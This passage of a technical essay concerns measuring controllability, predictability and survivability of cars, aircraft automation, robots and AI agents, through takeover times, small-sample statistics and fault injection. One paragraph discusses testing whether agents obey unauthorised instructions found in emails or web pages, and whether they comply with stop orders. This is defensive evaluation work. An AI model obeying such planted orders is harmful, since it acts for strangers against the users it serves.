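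Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, review 100 articles published since 2010. They consider the 2019 pooled average takeover time of 2.72 seconds good enough, so they don't calculate a new one. They compare it with a mean of 1.14 seconds, which they calculate from four car manufacturers' records of 1,143 takeovers. Nearly all the experiments behind the 2019 average used simulators, but the drivers and situations probably differed too, so simulators may not explain the whole gap. The gap does show that average takeover time varies with the conditions, so designers can't treat 2.72 seconds as a fixed value.

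### A fast takeover can be a bad one

Many experimenters stop timing a takeover when the steering wheel has turned by 2 degrees or the brake pedal has moved by 10 percent of its range. At 120 km/h, a car travels about 90 metres during a takeover time of 2.72 seconds, and the driver has only begun to steer or brake by then. Takeover time in these experiments is therefore shorter than the time until the driver has effective control.

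A short takeover time can be a bad sign. In a 2013 experiment that appears in both reviews, drivers intervened after 2.10 seconds on average when they had five seconds before the car reached its limit, and after 2.89 seconds when they had seven. Zhang and colleagues list it among several studies in which drivers under time pressure or mental strain responded fast but dangerously, with severe braking or steering. Ranking the two conditions by takeover time alone would favor the one that gave drivers less time to react.

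Researchers judge the quality of a takeover by indicators such as how close the car came to a collision, how sharply it braked or swerved, and how far it left its lane. Liang and colleagues found 38 such indicators and no accepted standard for choosing among them. The choice matters because the indicators can conflict. For example, a driver who brakes hard may stay far from the obstacle ahead and so score well on collision risk but badly on comfort.

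The *time budget* is the time between the request and the car reaching its limit. Researchers often use seven seconds, though some found this too short for distracted drivers. From the budgets that various studies recommend, Liang and colleagues calculate that drivers need an average of 6.00 seconds on top of a mean takeover time of 2.65 seconds. On this estimate, more than two-thirds of the necessary time comes after the first steering or braking. The estimate is rough because in eight of the eleven studies they tabulate, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested, so the researchers couldn't tell whether an even longer budget would be better.

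Giving drivers more time to take over helps only up to a point, because they may take a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues therefore describe an inverted U, in which results improve as the time budget grows beyond the takeover time and get worse when it becomes unnecessarily long. They propose that cars predict each driver's takeover time and add a buffer, but this relies on good predictions.

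Average takeover times also don't show how slow the slowest drivers are, and these drivers are the most likely to crash. Takeover times are skewed, with a long tail of slow responses. In a hypothetical group of drivers, the mean is 3 seconds and the standard deviation is 1.5 seconds. If their times follow a log-normal distribution, which has such a tail, about 2 percent of them won't have touched the controls after seven seconds. With a symmetrical normal distribution that has the same mean and standard deviation, the figure would be about 0.4 percent. A designer who wrongly assumed a normal distribution would underestimate the number of late drivers by a factor of five.

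Some cars on the market give drivers far less time than any of these budgets. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes road tests of two vehicles in which the takeover request came on average 0.56 seconds before one car left its lane and 0.47 seconds before the other did. Hardly anyone can respond that quickly, so drivers have to notice the problem before the car alerts them.

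### Controllability classes and the test with 20 participants

The car industry also uses "controllability" as a formal rating. Under ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, engineers rate each hazardous event by how severe the harm could be, how often the vehicle is in the relevant situation, and how well the people involved could avoid the harm. The third rating, the controllability class, runs from C0 (controllable in general) through C1 (simply controllable) and C2 (normally controllable) to C3 (difficult to control or uncontrollable). Worse ratings lead to stricter requirements for the system's design.

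A controllability class applies to an event rather than a vehicle. In *ISO 26262 Controllability Evaluation Technique by Expert Riders* (Kawakoshi, Kobayashi and Hasegawa, 2015), expert riders experienced faults on real vehicles. They rated unintended acceleration anywhere from C0 to C3, depending on its strength, but rated unintended deceleration in a turn as C0 at every strength. The riders largely agreed with each other, which suggests that the method is consistent but is little evidence of how a beginner would cope with the same fault.

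Testing ordinary people avoids this problem but requires deciding how many to test. The *Code of Practice for the Design and Evaluation of ADAS* (2009), from the European driver-assistance project PReVENT, proposes methods for evaluating controllability. The industry commonly tests 20 participants and requires all of them to succeed.

What does such a result prove? If the true success rate among drivers is $p$ and the participants are a random sample, the probability that all 20 succeed is $p^{20}$. The lowest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95 percent confidence is the one that would produce it 5 percent of the time:

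$$p^{20}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=0.05^{1/20}\approx0.86$$

If all 20 participants succeed, we can be 95 percent confident that at least 86 percent of drivers would cope. A single failure among the 20 lowers that bound to about 78 percent. Showing a rate of at least 99 percent with the same confidence takes 299 successes without a failure, since 299 is the smallest $n$ for which $0.99^n\le0.05$.

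The test can also err in both directions. A system that one driver in ten can't control has a 12 percent chance of passing, since $0.9^{20}\approx0.12$. One that 99 percent of drivers can control has an 18 percent chance of failing. Twenty participants are enough to reveal a serious problem but far too few to show that a problem is rare. Testing each person 15 times wouldn't be equivalent to testing 300 people, because the repetitions aren't independent and people get better with practice.

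### Stopping a software agent

For a software agent, the number of actions it takes before stopping is more informative than the number of seconds. Suppose an agent tidying a mailbox acts every two seconds and its user needs ten seconds to notice a mistake and press stop. About five more actions will run. The user can undo them if they all move messages to an archive, but not if one sends a confidential file to a customer. A test should therefore count how many actions run after the mistake, how many of those run after the stop order, and how many nobody can undo. It should also check that everything stops, including any programs the agent launched and any other agents it gave work to.

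When an agent is slow, there may be time to stop an action before it takes effect. In one run from *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026), an agent playing a colour-matching game chose a cyan square but took 5.8 seconds to produce the click. The squares had moved by then, and a separate program watching the screen discarded the click before it took effect. The watcher was automatic, so the example isn't evidence about how quickly people intervene. But software could use the same delay to check for a user's stop order immediately before each action, so that the order would prevent the next action instead of arriving too late.

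Another approach is to make actions reversible. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes a user study in which 37 people worked with two interfaces to a computer-use agent, which operates ordinary programs through the screen. One interface was conversational, and the other added checkpoints that people could return to and showed which steps they could reverse. Participants rated their control over recovery at 5.56 out of 7 with the checkpoints and 4.63 without; 22 rated the checkpoint interface higher, and 13 rated the conversational one higher. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.005), but the ratings measure how much control people felt they had, and people could feel confident about a checkpoint that fails to restore what they need.

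A stop button or checkpoint is useful only once someone notices that the agent has made a mistake, and noticing can be the slowest step. In a study from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), 12 employees of a large technology company reviewed real runs of Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5. The researchers favoured tasks that nobody can verify from a single screenshot and gave participants about five minutes for each, which is long enough for an agent to do a lot of damage. The sample is too small to establish reliability. Even if all 12 people had caught a given error, the calculation above would guarantee a detection rate of only 78 percent, and these people already had experience with agents.

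*Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025) used a different method, a *Wizard-of-Oz* study with 20 participants, in which a person plays the part of the machine. This is a good way to learn which controls people want before anyone builds them. It can't measure how quickly a real agent would comply with an instruction to stop, because the person playing the agent already understands the instruction. Researchers have also tested directly whether language models comply with instructions to stop, and the results vary with the model and the wording.

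Finally, the agent has to distinguish authorised orders from unauthorised ones. An agent that reads emails and web pages will come across instructions from strangers, so a test needs to include orders from people who aren't authorised. Testers can then report how often the agent obeys its user and how often it obeys somebody else. Whether it is worse to ignore the user or to obey a stranger depends on the order. Obeying a stranger's order to stop usually wastes some time, while obeying a stranger's order to start a bank transfer could be very costly. It is therefore reasonable to let more people stop a machine than start it, much as anyone on a factory floor may press the emergency stop. The exception is a machine that is dangerous to stop, like the car in the middle lane.

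### Does automation erode the ability to intervene?

Lisanne Bainbridge, a cognitive psychologist, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating most of a job creates new problems for the person responsible for the rest. Operators no longer practise their skills in everyday work and have to spend their time on exhausting monitoring. They must still step in on the rare occasions when something goes wrong, which is often difficult, so they need more training than before. If she is right, a more reliable machine could be less controllable, because its supervisor has less practice and less reason to pay attention.

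The driving experiments support part of this argument. Drivers who are looking at a phone or have their eyes closed take longer to intervene, but it is less clear whether automation causes drivers to lose attention. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe the earlier findings on partial automation as mixed.

The evidence on skill is also indirect. In *Highly automated driving*, a study of which abilities help people avoid a collision during a takeover, working memory mattered most, followed by hand-eye coordination and driving experience. This suggests that people who lost their driving skills would take over less successfully. But the study compared different people, so it doesn't show anyone's skills declining. To test Bainbridge's claim properly, researchers would need to follow the same drivers over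 months or years of automated driving. Zhang and colleagues couldn't even analyse the effect of how long the car had driven itself before the request, because many papers didn't report it.

One reply to Bainbridge is that people can practise taking over. Drivers were about a second faster at their second takeover than at their first, which is a large gain from one repetition. Some of that gain probably came from expecting another request, since anticipating one saved about half a second in other experiments. Both takeovers also happened in the same experiment, so the gain may not last until a driver needs it a year later. Pilots and plant operators regularly rehearse emergencies for this reason.

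The other reply is to hand over control in stages, for example with an early warning to put the phone away and a later request to take the wheel. The effect of anticipation is some evidence for this, and Liang and colleagues cite studies in which longer time budgets led to steadier driving and fewer accidents. However, a warning restores attention but not skill. The machine must also detect the problem early, and the two cars that gave half a second's notice evidently did not.

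### Simulators and alerted volunteers

Only five of the 129 experiments in the 2019 meta-analysis used a real car. In a simulator, researchers can give every driver the same emergency without hurting anyone, but drivers who can't get hurt may feel less urgency. Zhang and colleagues think the direction of an effect probably carries over to real roads, while the number of seconds may not. It therefore seems safe to conclude that holding a phone slows drivers down, but much less safe to set a car's time budget from a simulator average.

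Volunteers also know that they are in an experiment, and many go through several takeovers in a session. The owner of an automated car may receive a first request after months without one, and laboratory averages include few such cases. Some participants never responded, and the published averages leave them out because they have no takeover time. These may be the most important cases for safety. Accidents can come from responses beyond the 99.999th percentile, such as those of a driver who has fallen asleep, and even an experiment with thousands of participants would be unlikely to include one.

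On real roads, it may be unclear when to start timing a takeover. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) points out that many drivers of partially automated cars intervene without any request. The researchers therefore measured the time from the driver's first action to the moment the automation switched off. This covers what drivers did with their hands and feet, but not how long they took to notice the problem and decide to act.

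## Prediction tests: predictability and effectiveness

A supervisor who expects a robot to turn towards the stairs can be ready to stop it, but if the turn surprises her, she has to notice it first. Measuring how well people anticipate a machine is therefore useful. Bradshaw and colleagues define predictability as the correlation between a machine's actual behaviour and what people forecast, and effectiveness as the correlation between its actual behaviour and what people want, so the same kind of test can measure both.

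### How to run the test

Suppose an agent buys office supplies and can either place an order itself or ask a manager for approval first. The tester chooses 100 orders, and people who know the agent about as well as its real users write down what they expect it to do with each one. They have to do this before they see any results, because outcomes tend to look obvious in hindsight. The tester then runs the agent on every order, logs what it does and compares the log with the forecasts.

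The choice of orders affects what the score means. A random sample of ordinary orders shows how often the agent would surprise its users in a normal week. Unusual orders reveal more surprises per hour of testing, but they make the agent look less predictable than it is in everyday use.

Many agents built on language models also behave partly at random, so the tester should run each order several times. If the agent asks for approval in seven out of ten runs of the same order, a yes-or-no forecast of whether it will ask can be right at most about 70 percent of the time. Training users wouldn't raise this limit, because it comes from the agent's inconsistency.

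### What correlation misses

The usual correlation coefficient divides the covariance of the forecasts $F$ and the actual values $A$ by the product of their standard deviations:

$$r=\frac{\operatorname{cov}(F,A)}{\sigma_F\,\sigma_A}$$

If the agent asks for approval in 95 of the 100 cases, an observer who always forecasts "asks" is right 95 percent of the time. But her forecasts never vary, so $\sigma_F$ is zero and the correlation is undefined.

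Correlation can also rank less accurate forecasts above more accurate ones. Forecasts of 2, 4 and 6 steps for jobs that take 4, 6 and 8 correlate perfectly, although each is two steps too low. Forecasts of 5, 6 and 5 steps for jobs that take 6, 5 and 6 are each wrong by only one step, but their correlation is −1, the worst possible.

Accuracy is easier to interpret, but only next to the *base rate*, which here is the accuracy of always forecasting the most common outcome. Compare the observer who always says "asks" with one who forecasts that the agent will act alone in 12 cases, and is right about four of them:

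| | Always forecasts "asks" | Forecasts "acts alone" 12 times |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 91% |
| Unapproved orders foreseen | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| False alarms | 0 | 8 |
| Correlation | Undefined | 0.48 |

The second observer is less accurate than the base rate, but her forecasts are more useful whenever missing an unapproved order is more than twice as bad as a false alarm, and far more useful if such an order can do serious damage. A tester should therefore report errors on rare, dangerous cases separately.

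Observers can also forecast in probabilities. Their forecasts are *calibrated* if, for example, the agent asks in 75 percent of the cases where they put the chance at 75 percent. If the agent asks about 95 of 100 orders, an observer who says "95 percent" for every order is perfectly calibrated but hasn't identified which orders to watch. A second observer might say "75 percent" for 20 orders, of which the agent asks about 15, and "100 percent" for the other 80, all of which it asks about. She is equally well calibrated, and she has also identified the orders that need attention. This improves her Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the agent asks, 0 if it doesn't). She scores 0.0375 and the first observer scores 0.0475, where lower is better.

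### Comparing behaviour with wishes

To measure effectiveness, the tester asks people to write down what they want the agent to do, instead of what they expect it to do. They write this before seeing the result, because afterwards they may approve of whatever happened.

Suppose the manager wants the agent to ask about 40 of the 100 orders. One agent asks about 95, including all 40, so it does what she wants in only 45 cases. Another asks about 30 of the 40 and nothing else, so it does what she wants in 90 cases. The second agent is much more effective by this count, but it places ten orders that she wanted to check, while the first only wastes her time. As with forecasts, the total doesn't show how serious the errors are.

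Wishes are harder to collect than forecasts. The manager may care that the paper arrives by Friday but not which supplier it comes from, so it makes sense to ask which outcomes she would accept rather than which one she prefers. People with equal authority can also disagree. If two managers want the same thing in only 80 percent of cases, an agent can match their wishes at most 90 percent of the time on average, because in the other 20 percent it can satisfy at most one of them.

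### Pilots and their autopilots

Some of the most detailed evidence on predictability comes from airliners. Cockpit automation has many *modes*, settings that determine what it controls and which targets it follows. AeroSafety World (2008) quotes Boeing researchers who counted about 25 modes in a typical airliner and found that some pilots wrongly assumed every vertical navigation mode took its altitude targets from the programmed flight plan.

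Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, first collected pilots' reports of problems with this automation. In 28 of them, the pilots described mode changes they hadn't commanded. For example, if a pilot sets a rate of climb too steep for the aircraft to maintain its speed, the system switches to a different mode to protect the speed, and the rate of climb can change dramatically.

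They then tested 20 airline pilots on a simulated one-hour flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown with this kind of automation, for about 1,000 hours on average, and six were finishing their training. During quiet phases of the flight, the experimenters asked the pilots what the system would do next or how they would respond to certain events.

| What the pilots had to know | Pilots who knew |
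|---|---|
| The full sequence of mode indications during takeoff | 1 of 20 |
| The two most important of those indications | 5 of 20 |
| To disconnect the autothrottle when aborting a takeoff at 40 knots | 4 of 20 |
| The altitude at which the go-around mode becomes available | 5 of 20 |
| All three ways to leave the approach mode | 3 of 20 |

The answers to the question about the aborted takeoff are the most worrying. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle, which controls the engines' thrust, pushes the throttles forward again after the pilot pulls them back. Sixteen pilots described a procedure that left the autothrottle connected. Yet fewer than six had difficulty with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route. So people can operate a machine competently for years without being able to predict what it will do in an emergency. They may not realise this either, as one pilot found, who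 said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

These figures don't show how often pilots mispredict the automation on an ordinary flight, because Sarter and Woods chose situations they already knew were difficult. And a pilot who can't name the indications on a display may still know what the aircraft will do. The aborted takeoff is stronger evidence, because in that case the missing knowledge would change what happens to the aircraft.

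Part of the problem was poor feedback. When the experimenters cut off the signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway, some pilots took several minutes to notice even though they were looking straight at the relevant display, where the only sign of trouble was that some symbols had disappeared. *Team Play with a Powerful and Independent Agent*, a full-mission simulation study on the more advanced Airbus A-320, found that mode errors and surprises still occurred, and there seemed to be more opportunities for pilots to intervene late or not at all.

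### Forecasting the mode as well as the behaviour

The cockpit results illustrate a difficulty that comes with adjustable autonomy. Someone who watches a machine with a single mode only has to forecast its behaviour in that mode. If the mode can change, they have to forecast the change as well. With $M$ for the mode, $B$ for the behaviour and $K$ for what the observer knows, the total uncertainty is

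$$H(M,B\mid K)=H(M\mid K)+H(B\mid M,K)$$

where $H$ is entropy, as before. The term $H(M\mid K)$ is the uncertainty about the mode, and $H(B\mid M,K)$ is what remains when the observer knows the mode. Uncertainty about the mode is harmless when all the modes would lead to the same action, but that is rarely the case for long.

A test can separate prediction errors caused by not knowing the machine's mode from other errors by asking people what the machine will do, once with the mode given and once without. If they are right 95 percent of the time when told the mode and 80 percent when not, a clearer mode display could improve their accuracy by up to 15 percentage points. Reducing the remaining 5 percent of errors would require something else, such as training in how each mode works.

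People also need to know the current mode before they can forecast the next one. In a survey of 276 US airline pilots published in AeroSafety World (2010), 62 percent said they nearly always checked that the navigation mode was engaged after reprogramming the route, but only 20 percent said they nearly always checked the automation mode after an interruption, such as a cabin problem. The habit of checking settings after changing them oneself offers little protection against a machine that changes its own mode.

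Letting only the person change the mode would avoid such surprises, but people make mistakes too. On 11 occasions in Sarter and Woods's experiment, pilots entered a new target and forgot to activate the mode that would use it. The six trainees made nine of these mistakes, which suggests that experience helps. Experience also seemed to help pilots predict mode changes. None of the trainees could say what the system would do if the rate of climb was too steep, while nine of the 14 experienced pilots could.

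### Expected motion and revealing motion

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two qualities of a robot's motion. Motion is *predictable* if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and *legible* if an observer who doesn't know the goal can work it out from the motion. The paper's model assumes that people expect a robot to move efficiently towards its goal. It predicts that the two qualities can conflict, and the paper's experiments supported this prediction.

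In a constructed example, a robot arm reaches for one of two side-by-side cups, and an observer initially thinks each is equally likely to be the goal. The table gives the probability of two opening movements for each goal and what the observer should conclude from each movement by Bayes' rule.

| Opening movement | Probability if the goal is the left cup | Probability if the goal is the right cup | Observer's belief that the goal is the left cup |
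|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly straight ahead | 0.50 | 0.40 | 56% |
| Wide swing to the left | 0.10 | 0.01 | 91% |

When the robot is reaching for the left cup, the wide swing is one-fifth as likely as the straight movement, so it is less predictable. But it is far more legible, because the robot would hardly ever move that way to reach the right cup.

Exaggerating a robot's motion helps only up to a point. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) describes a method that makes a robot's motion more legible but keeps it within a set distance of what people expect. Novices found it significantly easier to tell what the robot was doing when its motion stayed within this limit. When the motion exceeded it, they became confused and significantly less confident that they knew the robot's intent.

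A prediction test therefore needs to specify what its observers know. The person who sent a robot to fetch the left cup will probably prefer the straight movement, while a colleague reaching across the same table would benefit more from the swing. The same movement could get a high score from one and a low score from the other.

### Guessing what a language model can do

People who ask a language model a question need to predict whether its answer will be right, though they usually can't predict the answer itself. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) examines how people make this prediction. Participants in an online survey estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 such judgements on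 questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law to tracking the positions of football players.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one didn't change people's estimate of how likely it was to answer the other correctly. A wrong answer was more likely to change the estimate than a right one. Some of the generalisations people made were mistaken. For example, one model correctly worked out a quantity in economics, which made people more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it then got the arithmetic wrong.

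A more capable model can be less effective if users misjudge what it can do. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Users give the first model only arithmetic, and it gets every question right. They assume the second can also do single-variable calculus, so they give it all three kinds of question. With ten questions of each kind, it gets 20 right and 10 wrong. Its accuracy is lower than the first model's, but it also gives ten more right answers, so its users are worse off only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

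To compare real models, Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model on the survey responses and used it to estimate what people would believe. They then scored eight models available at the time, varying how heavily errors counted. When users would rely on a model if they thought it more than 50 percent likely to be right, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569. When users required 99 percent, GPT-4 had the worst score, 0.379, while Alpaca, a much weaker model, scored 0.392. A capable model gives people many right answers to generalise from, so they can become too confident about the questions it gets wrong.

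The reversal is interesting but small. At the 99 percent threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how confident people are when the model is wrong, and the figures imply that this confidence averaged roughly 62 percent for GPT-4 and 61 percent for Alpaca. All these models are long out of date, and people have had time to learn more about what language models do badly. The ranking is now only of historical interest, but the method would work just as well for current models.

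Another option is to have the model predict its own success, which matters for agents that hand over a task when they expect to fail. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* that every model they tested was overconfident, although most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would complete from tasks they wouldn't. Newer and larger models were generally no better at making this distinction, except among Anthropic's Claude models.

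Barkan and colleagues found that several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through a task with many steps. Constant overconfidence would be fairly easy to correct. If an agent predicts an 80 percent chance of success whenever its real success rate is 60 percent, the designer can raise the confidence level below which it asks for help. A fixed correction like this would fail if overconfidence grew as a long task went wrong. After experiencing failure, some models became less overconfident and made better decisions, but others did not improve.

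### Testing explanations by the forecasts they improve

If people can't forecast a machine well, an explanation of its behaviour might help. Researchers call the ability to predict a model's outputs from its explanations *simulatability*. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures the benefit of an explanation as

$$\text{simulatability gain}=\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}$$

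The subtraction removes credit for forecasts that people would have got right anyway. The starting accuracy still matters, because an improvement from 90 to 95 percent removes half of the errors, while an improvement from 50 to 55 percent removes only a tenth.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two versions of the test. In *forward simulation*, the observer sees an input and an explanation and forecasts the output. In *counterfactual simulation*, the observer also sees the output, and forecasts what the model would do if the input were slightly different. For instance, if a model rejects a loan application and gives the applicant's low income as the reason, the observer forecasts its decision for the same applicant with a higher income.

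In the forward version, the explanation may give away the answer. If an agent explains that it is unsure and would like a second opinion, anyone can predict that it will ask for one without learning anything about how it decides. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) avoids this by using only explanations that point to parts of the input. The counterfactual version is a better test of whether people have understood something they can use again.

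In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), both human users and language models predict a model's behaviour before and after seeing its explanations. Many researchers use only language models as predictors, since studies with people are slow and expensive. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* takes this approach and concludes that models' explanations of their own answers help predict their behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* argues that the substitution is justified because simulatability correlates with people's ratings of how useful explanations are.

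*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models used in this way can bypass the explanations. For example, a model might predict another model's answer by solving the problem itself. It would then do equally well with and without the explanation, so the test would show no gain even if the explanation would help a person. A gain may also not carry over to people, because a language model may be able to use a long technical explanation that most people wouldn't read. Tests with models are reasonable for choosing which explanations to try on people, but they can't establish that a system is predictable to its users. Tests of answers also can't replace tests of actions, such as whether an agent will go ahead with a purchase or stop and ask.

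### Does a capable machine have to surprise people?

A chess player who could predict every move of a chess program could play as well as the program and would not need it. The same is true of an agent that finds cheaper flights or better proofs than its user can. On this view, a very high predictability score is a bad sign, and a designer who tries to maximise it will remove what makes the machine useful.

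This is a good objection to scoring forecasts of individual actions. But the chess player can still forecast that the program will make only legal moves and will probably win. Similarly, someone who uses an agent to book travel may not know which flight it will choose but still be sure that it will spend less than £400 and ask before it pays. A test can score forecasts of such limits instead of the exact choice.

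The limits have to be narrow enough to be informative. A forecast that a delivery robot will stay in the building is almost always right, but it doesn't help anyone avoid the robot in a corridor. The tester also needs to score effectiveness, because a machine can stay within every limit and still do something unwelcome. For example, a user might correctly predict the price of a £390 flight but be annoyed that the machine booked one that leaves at 5 a.m. and has two changes.

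As with the test on 20 drivers, a perfect record doesn't prove much unless it is long. After 100 bookings that all stay below £400, the breach rate could still be almost 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. That rate may be acceptable for a limit on flight prices, but not for a limit on who can see the traveller's passport details.

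## Fault injection and forbidden-action tests: survivability and safety

An agent that has stayed below its price limit on 100 bookings may still exceed it when the payment service fails halfway through a purchase. To find out, a tester has to make the service fail. Deliberately causing failures to see how a system responds is called *fault injection*, and it is the main way to measure survivability. To measure safety, testers usually list dangerous actions in advance and count how often the system attempts or completes them.

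### Breaking a part and measuring what is left

Testers can disable any part the machine depends on. They might cover a delivery robot's camera or jam its radio link. With a software agent, they might withdraw a password or make a tool return errors. Zieba, Polet and colleagues (2009) point out in *Resilience of a human-robot system using adjustable autonomy and human-robot collaborative control* that a remotely steered robot's efficiency depends heavily on how involved its operator is, so tests should also include periods when the operator doesn't respond.

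The results worth recording are the share of missions finished, the time the machine takes to recover, and the share of normal performance it keeps. If $P_0$ is normal performance and $P(t)$ is performance at time $t$ after the fault, the share kept over a period $T$ is

$$\text{share kept}=\frac{1}{P_0\,T}\int_0^T P(t)\,dt$$

Which machine looks better can depend on $T$. Suppose two robots each make 20 deliveries an hour until a tester disables a camera on each. The first slows to 5 an hour for six minutes while it recalibrates, then continues at 15 an hour. The second stops for 12 minutes, then returns to full speed.

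| | First robot | Second robot |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest rate | 5 an hour | 0 |
| Time until it settles | 6 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Share kept over 20 minutes | 60% | 40% |
| Share kept over an hour | 70% | 80% |

The second robot catches up after 36 minutes, so it is better for a long shift but worse for an urgent delivery. The tester should also count only deliveries that people wanted, because a robot that keeps running at full speed but takes parcels to the wrong rooms hasn't usefully survived the fault.

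Testers also have to decide whether to score survival for each part or for the system as a whole. Baker and Phillips (2025), in *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy*, give the example of a fuse, which destroys itself to protect the rest of the circuit. Similarly, a drone swarm that sacrifices one member to finish a search could score well overall even though the lost drone would score zero.

### Recovery and anticipation in a ground robot

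Zieba's group, at the University of Valenciennes in France, treats adjustable autonomy as a means to *resilience*, the ability to maintain or recover a stable state under disturbance. This is close to survivability but also covers human errors and events in the surroundings. One of their two indicators is the *recovery rate*, the share of errors that somebody puts right:

$$PR=\frac{RE_{HH}+RE_{HR}+RE_{RR}+RE_{RH}}{E_H+E_R}$$

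$E_H$ and $E_R$ are the numbers of errors that the human and the robot make. In the numerator, the first small letter shows who made the error and the second shows who corrected it.

In a hypothetical example, a robot makes 16 errors and its operator makes 4. The operator corrects 9 of the robot's errors and 2 of their own, while the robot corrects 3 of its own and 1 of the operator's. Together they correct 15 of the 20 errors, a recovery rate of 75 percent. If the robot makes the same 16 errors without the operator, it corrects only 3, and the rate drops to 19 percent. Reporting only the first rate would hide how much recovery depends on the operator.

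The other indicator, the *anticipation rate*, is the share of *affordances* that the system handles correctly. Affordances are possibilities for action in the surroundings, such as a road that the robot can follow. The count includes hidden affordances that the system detects, and false ones that it recognises as false, such as a strip of mud that looks like a road.

Zieba and colleagues tested both indicators in a simulation of a ground vehicle that had to reach a goal on a map with obstacles. Operators used three modes. In teleoperation, they steered the vehicle themselves. In *traded control*, the vehicle drove itself, and the operator could take over if it got into difficulty. In *shared control*, the operator planned the route with waypoints and the vehicle followed it, though the operator could still take over. On some missions the vehicle had to avoid every obstacle, while on others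 it could cross some of them but would be damaged.

| Mode and rule | Mean recovery rate | Mean anticipation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Traded control, must avoid obstacles | 38.1% | Not reported |
| Traded control, may cross some | 13.1% | Not reported |
| Shared control, must avoid obstacles | 1.9% | 74.8% |
| Shared control, may cross some | 3.1% | 15.5% |

(The paper's text attributes the 38.1 percent to missions where the vehicle could cross obstacles, which contradicts the paper's table.) Missions were fastest when the operator planned and the vehicle drove. Mission length varied most in teleoperation, because some operators steered much better than others.

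These figures don't follow the formulas. The researchers calculated the recovery rate by dividing the number of times the operator took over by 35, their estimate of the average number of opportunities for trouble on the map. They calculated the anticipation rate by dividing the number of waypoints by the same 35. A recovery rate of 38.1 percent means about 13 takeovers, whether or not each one solved a problem, and an anticipation rate of 74.8 percent means about 26 waypoints. A vehicle that never got into difficulty would have a recovery rate of zero. The very low recovery rates in shared control are probably a good sign, since careful planning left the operators with little to correct.

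When the rule changed to let the vehicle cross some obstacles, operators in shared control set far fewer waypoints, and missions took about as long as before. Zieba and colleagues attribute this to the value of adapting constraints to the situation. But mission time doesn't measure damage from crossing obstacles, so the operators may have saved effort by exposing the vehicle to more damage.

The paper doesn't state how many operators took part, and the results varied a lot (the standard deviation of the 38.1 percent is 19 percentage points). The experiment included no broken sensors or radio links, so it is better evidence about coping with difficult ground than about surviving failures. The group presented a general framework in *Principles of adjustable autonomy* (Zieba, Polet and Vanderhaegen, 2010). *Using adjustable autonomy and human–machine cooperation to make a human–machine system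 resilient* (Zieba, Vanderhaegen and Polet, 2011) proposed planning algorithms for such a vehicle and examined the model's feasibility in another simulation.

### Injecting faults into AI agents

Fault injection is much easier in software, because a tester can make a tool fail hundreds of times without damaging anything. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used it in a wider study of agents built on 15 language models, which three companies released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The study used two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA's 165 tasks for a general assistant involve browsing the web and working with files. In τ-bench, the agent serves simulated airline customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. The study included only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, because an earlier check had found errors in the other 24.

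They divide reliability into four dimensions, which correspond only loosely to Bradshaw's criteria:

| Dimension | What the researchers measured | Closest of the seven criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task have the same result, take similar steps and use similar resources | Predictability, since inconsistency limits how well anyone can forecast |
| Robustness | How much success remains under tool faults, changed data formats or reworded instructions | Survivability for the faults, adaptability for the rest |
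| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success | Part of predictability, but no person makes a forecast |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the result is | Safety |

Rabanser and colleagues measured robustness to faults by making tools time out, reject the agent's credentials or return errors, with a probability of 0.2. They divided the agent's success rate under these conditions by its normal success rate and capped the score at 1. An agent that completes 80 percent of tasks normally and 72 percent with faults scores 0.9. One that completes 40 percent normally and 38 percent with faults scores 0.95, although it finishes only about half as many tasks. The ratio deliberately separates robustness from capability, but anyone choosing an agent needs to know both.

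Most models scored close to the maximum when tools failed or data formats changed. Rewording the instructions lowered scores more, and the models differed more in how well they coped. The researchers find it counterintuitive that agents handle technical faults better than reworded instructions.

Part of the explanation may be that many faults disappear when the agent tries again. Suppose a task needs ten successful tool calls, and each attempt fails independently with a probability of 0.2. An agent that never retries completes all ten calls in only 11 percent of tasks, while one that retries each call up to twice completes them in 92 percent. An outage that lasts all afternoon would be a much harder test, because immediate retries would fail too.

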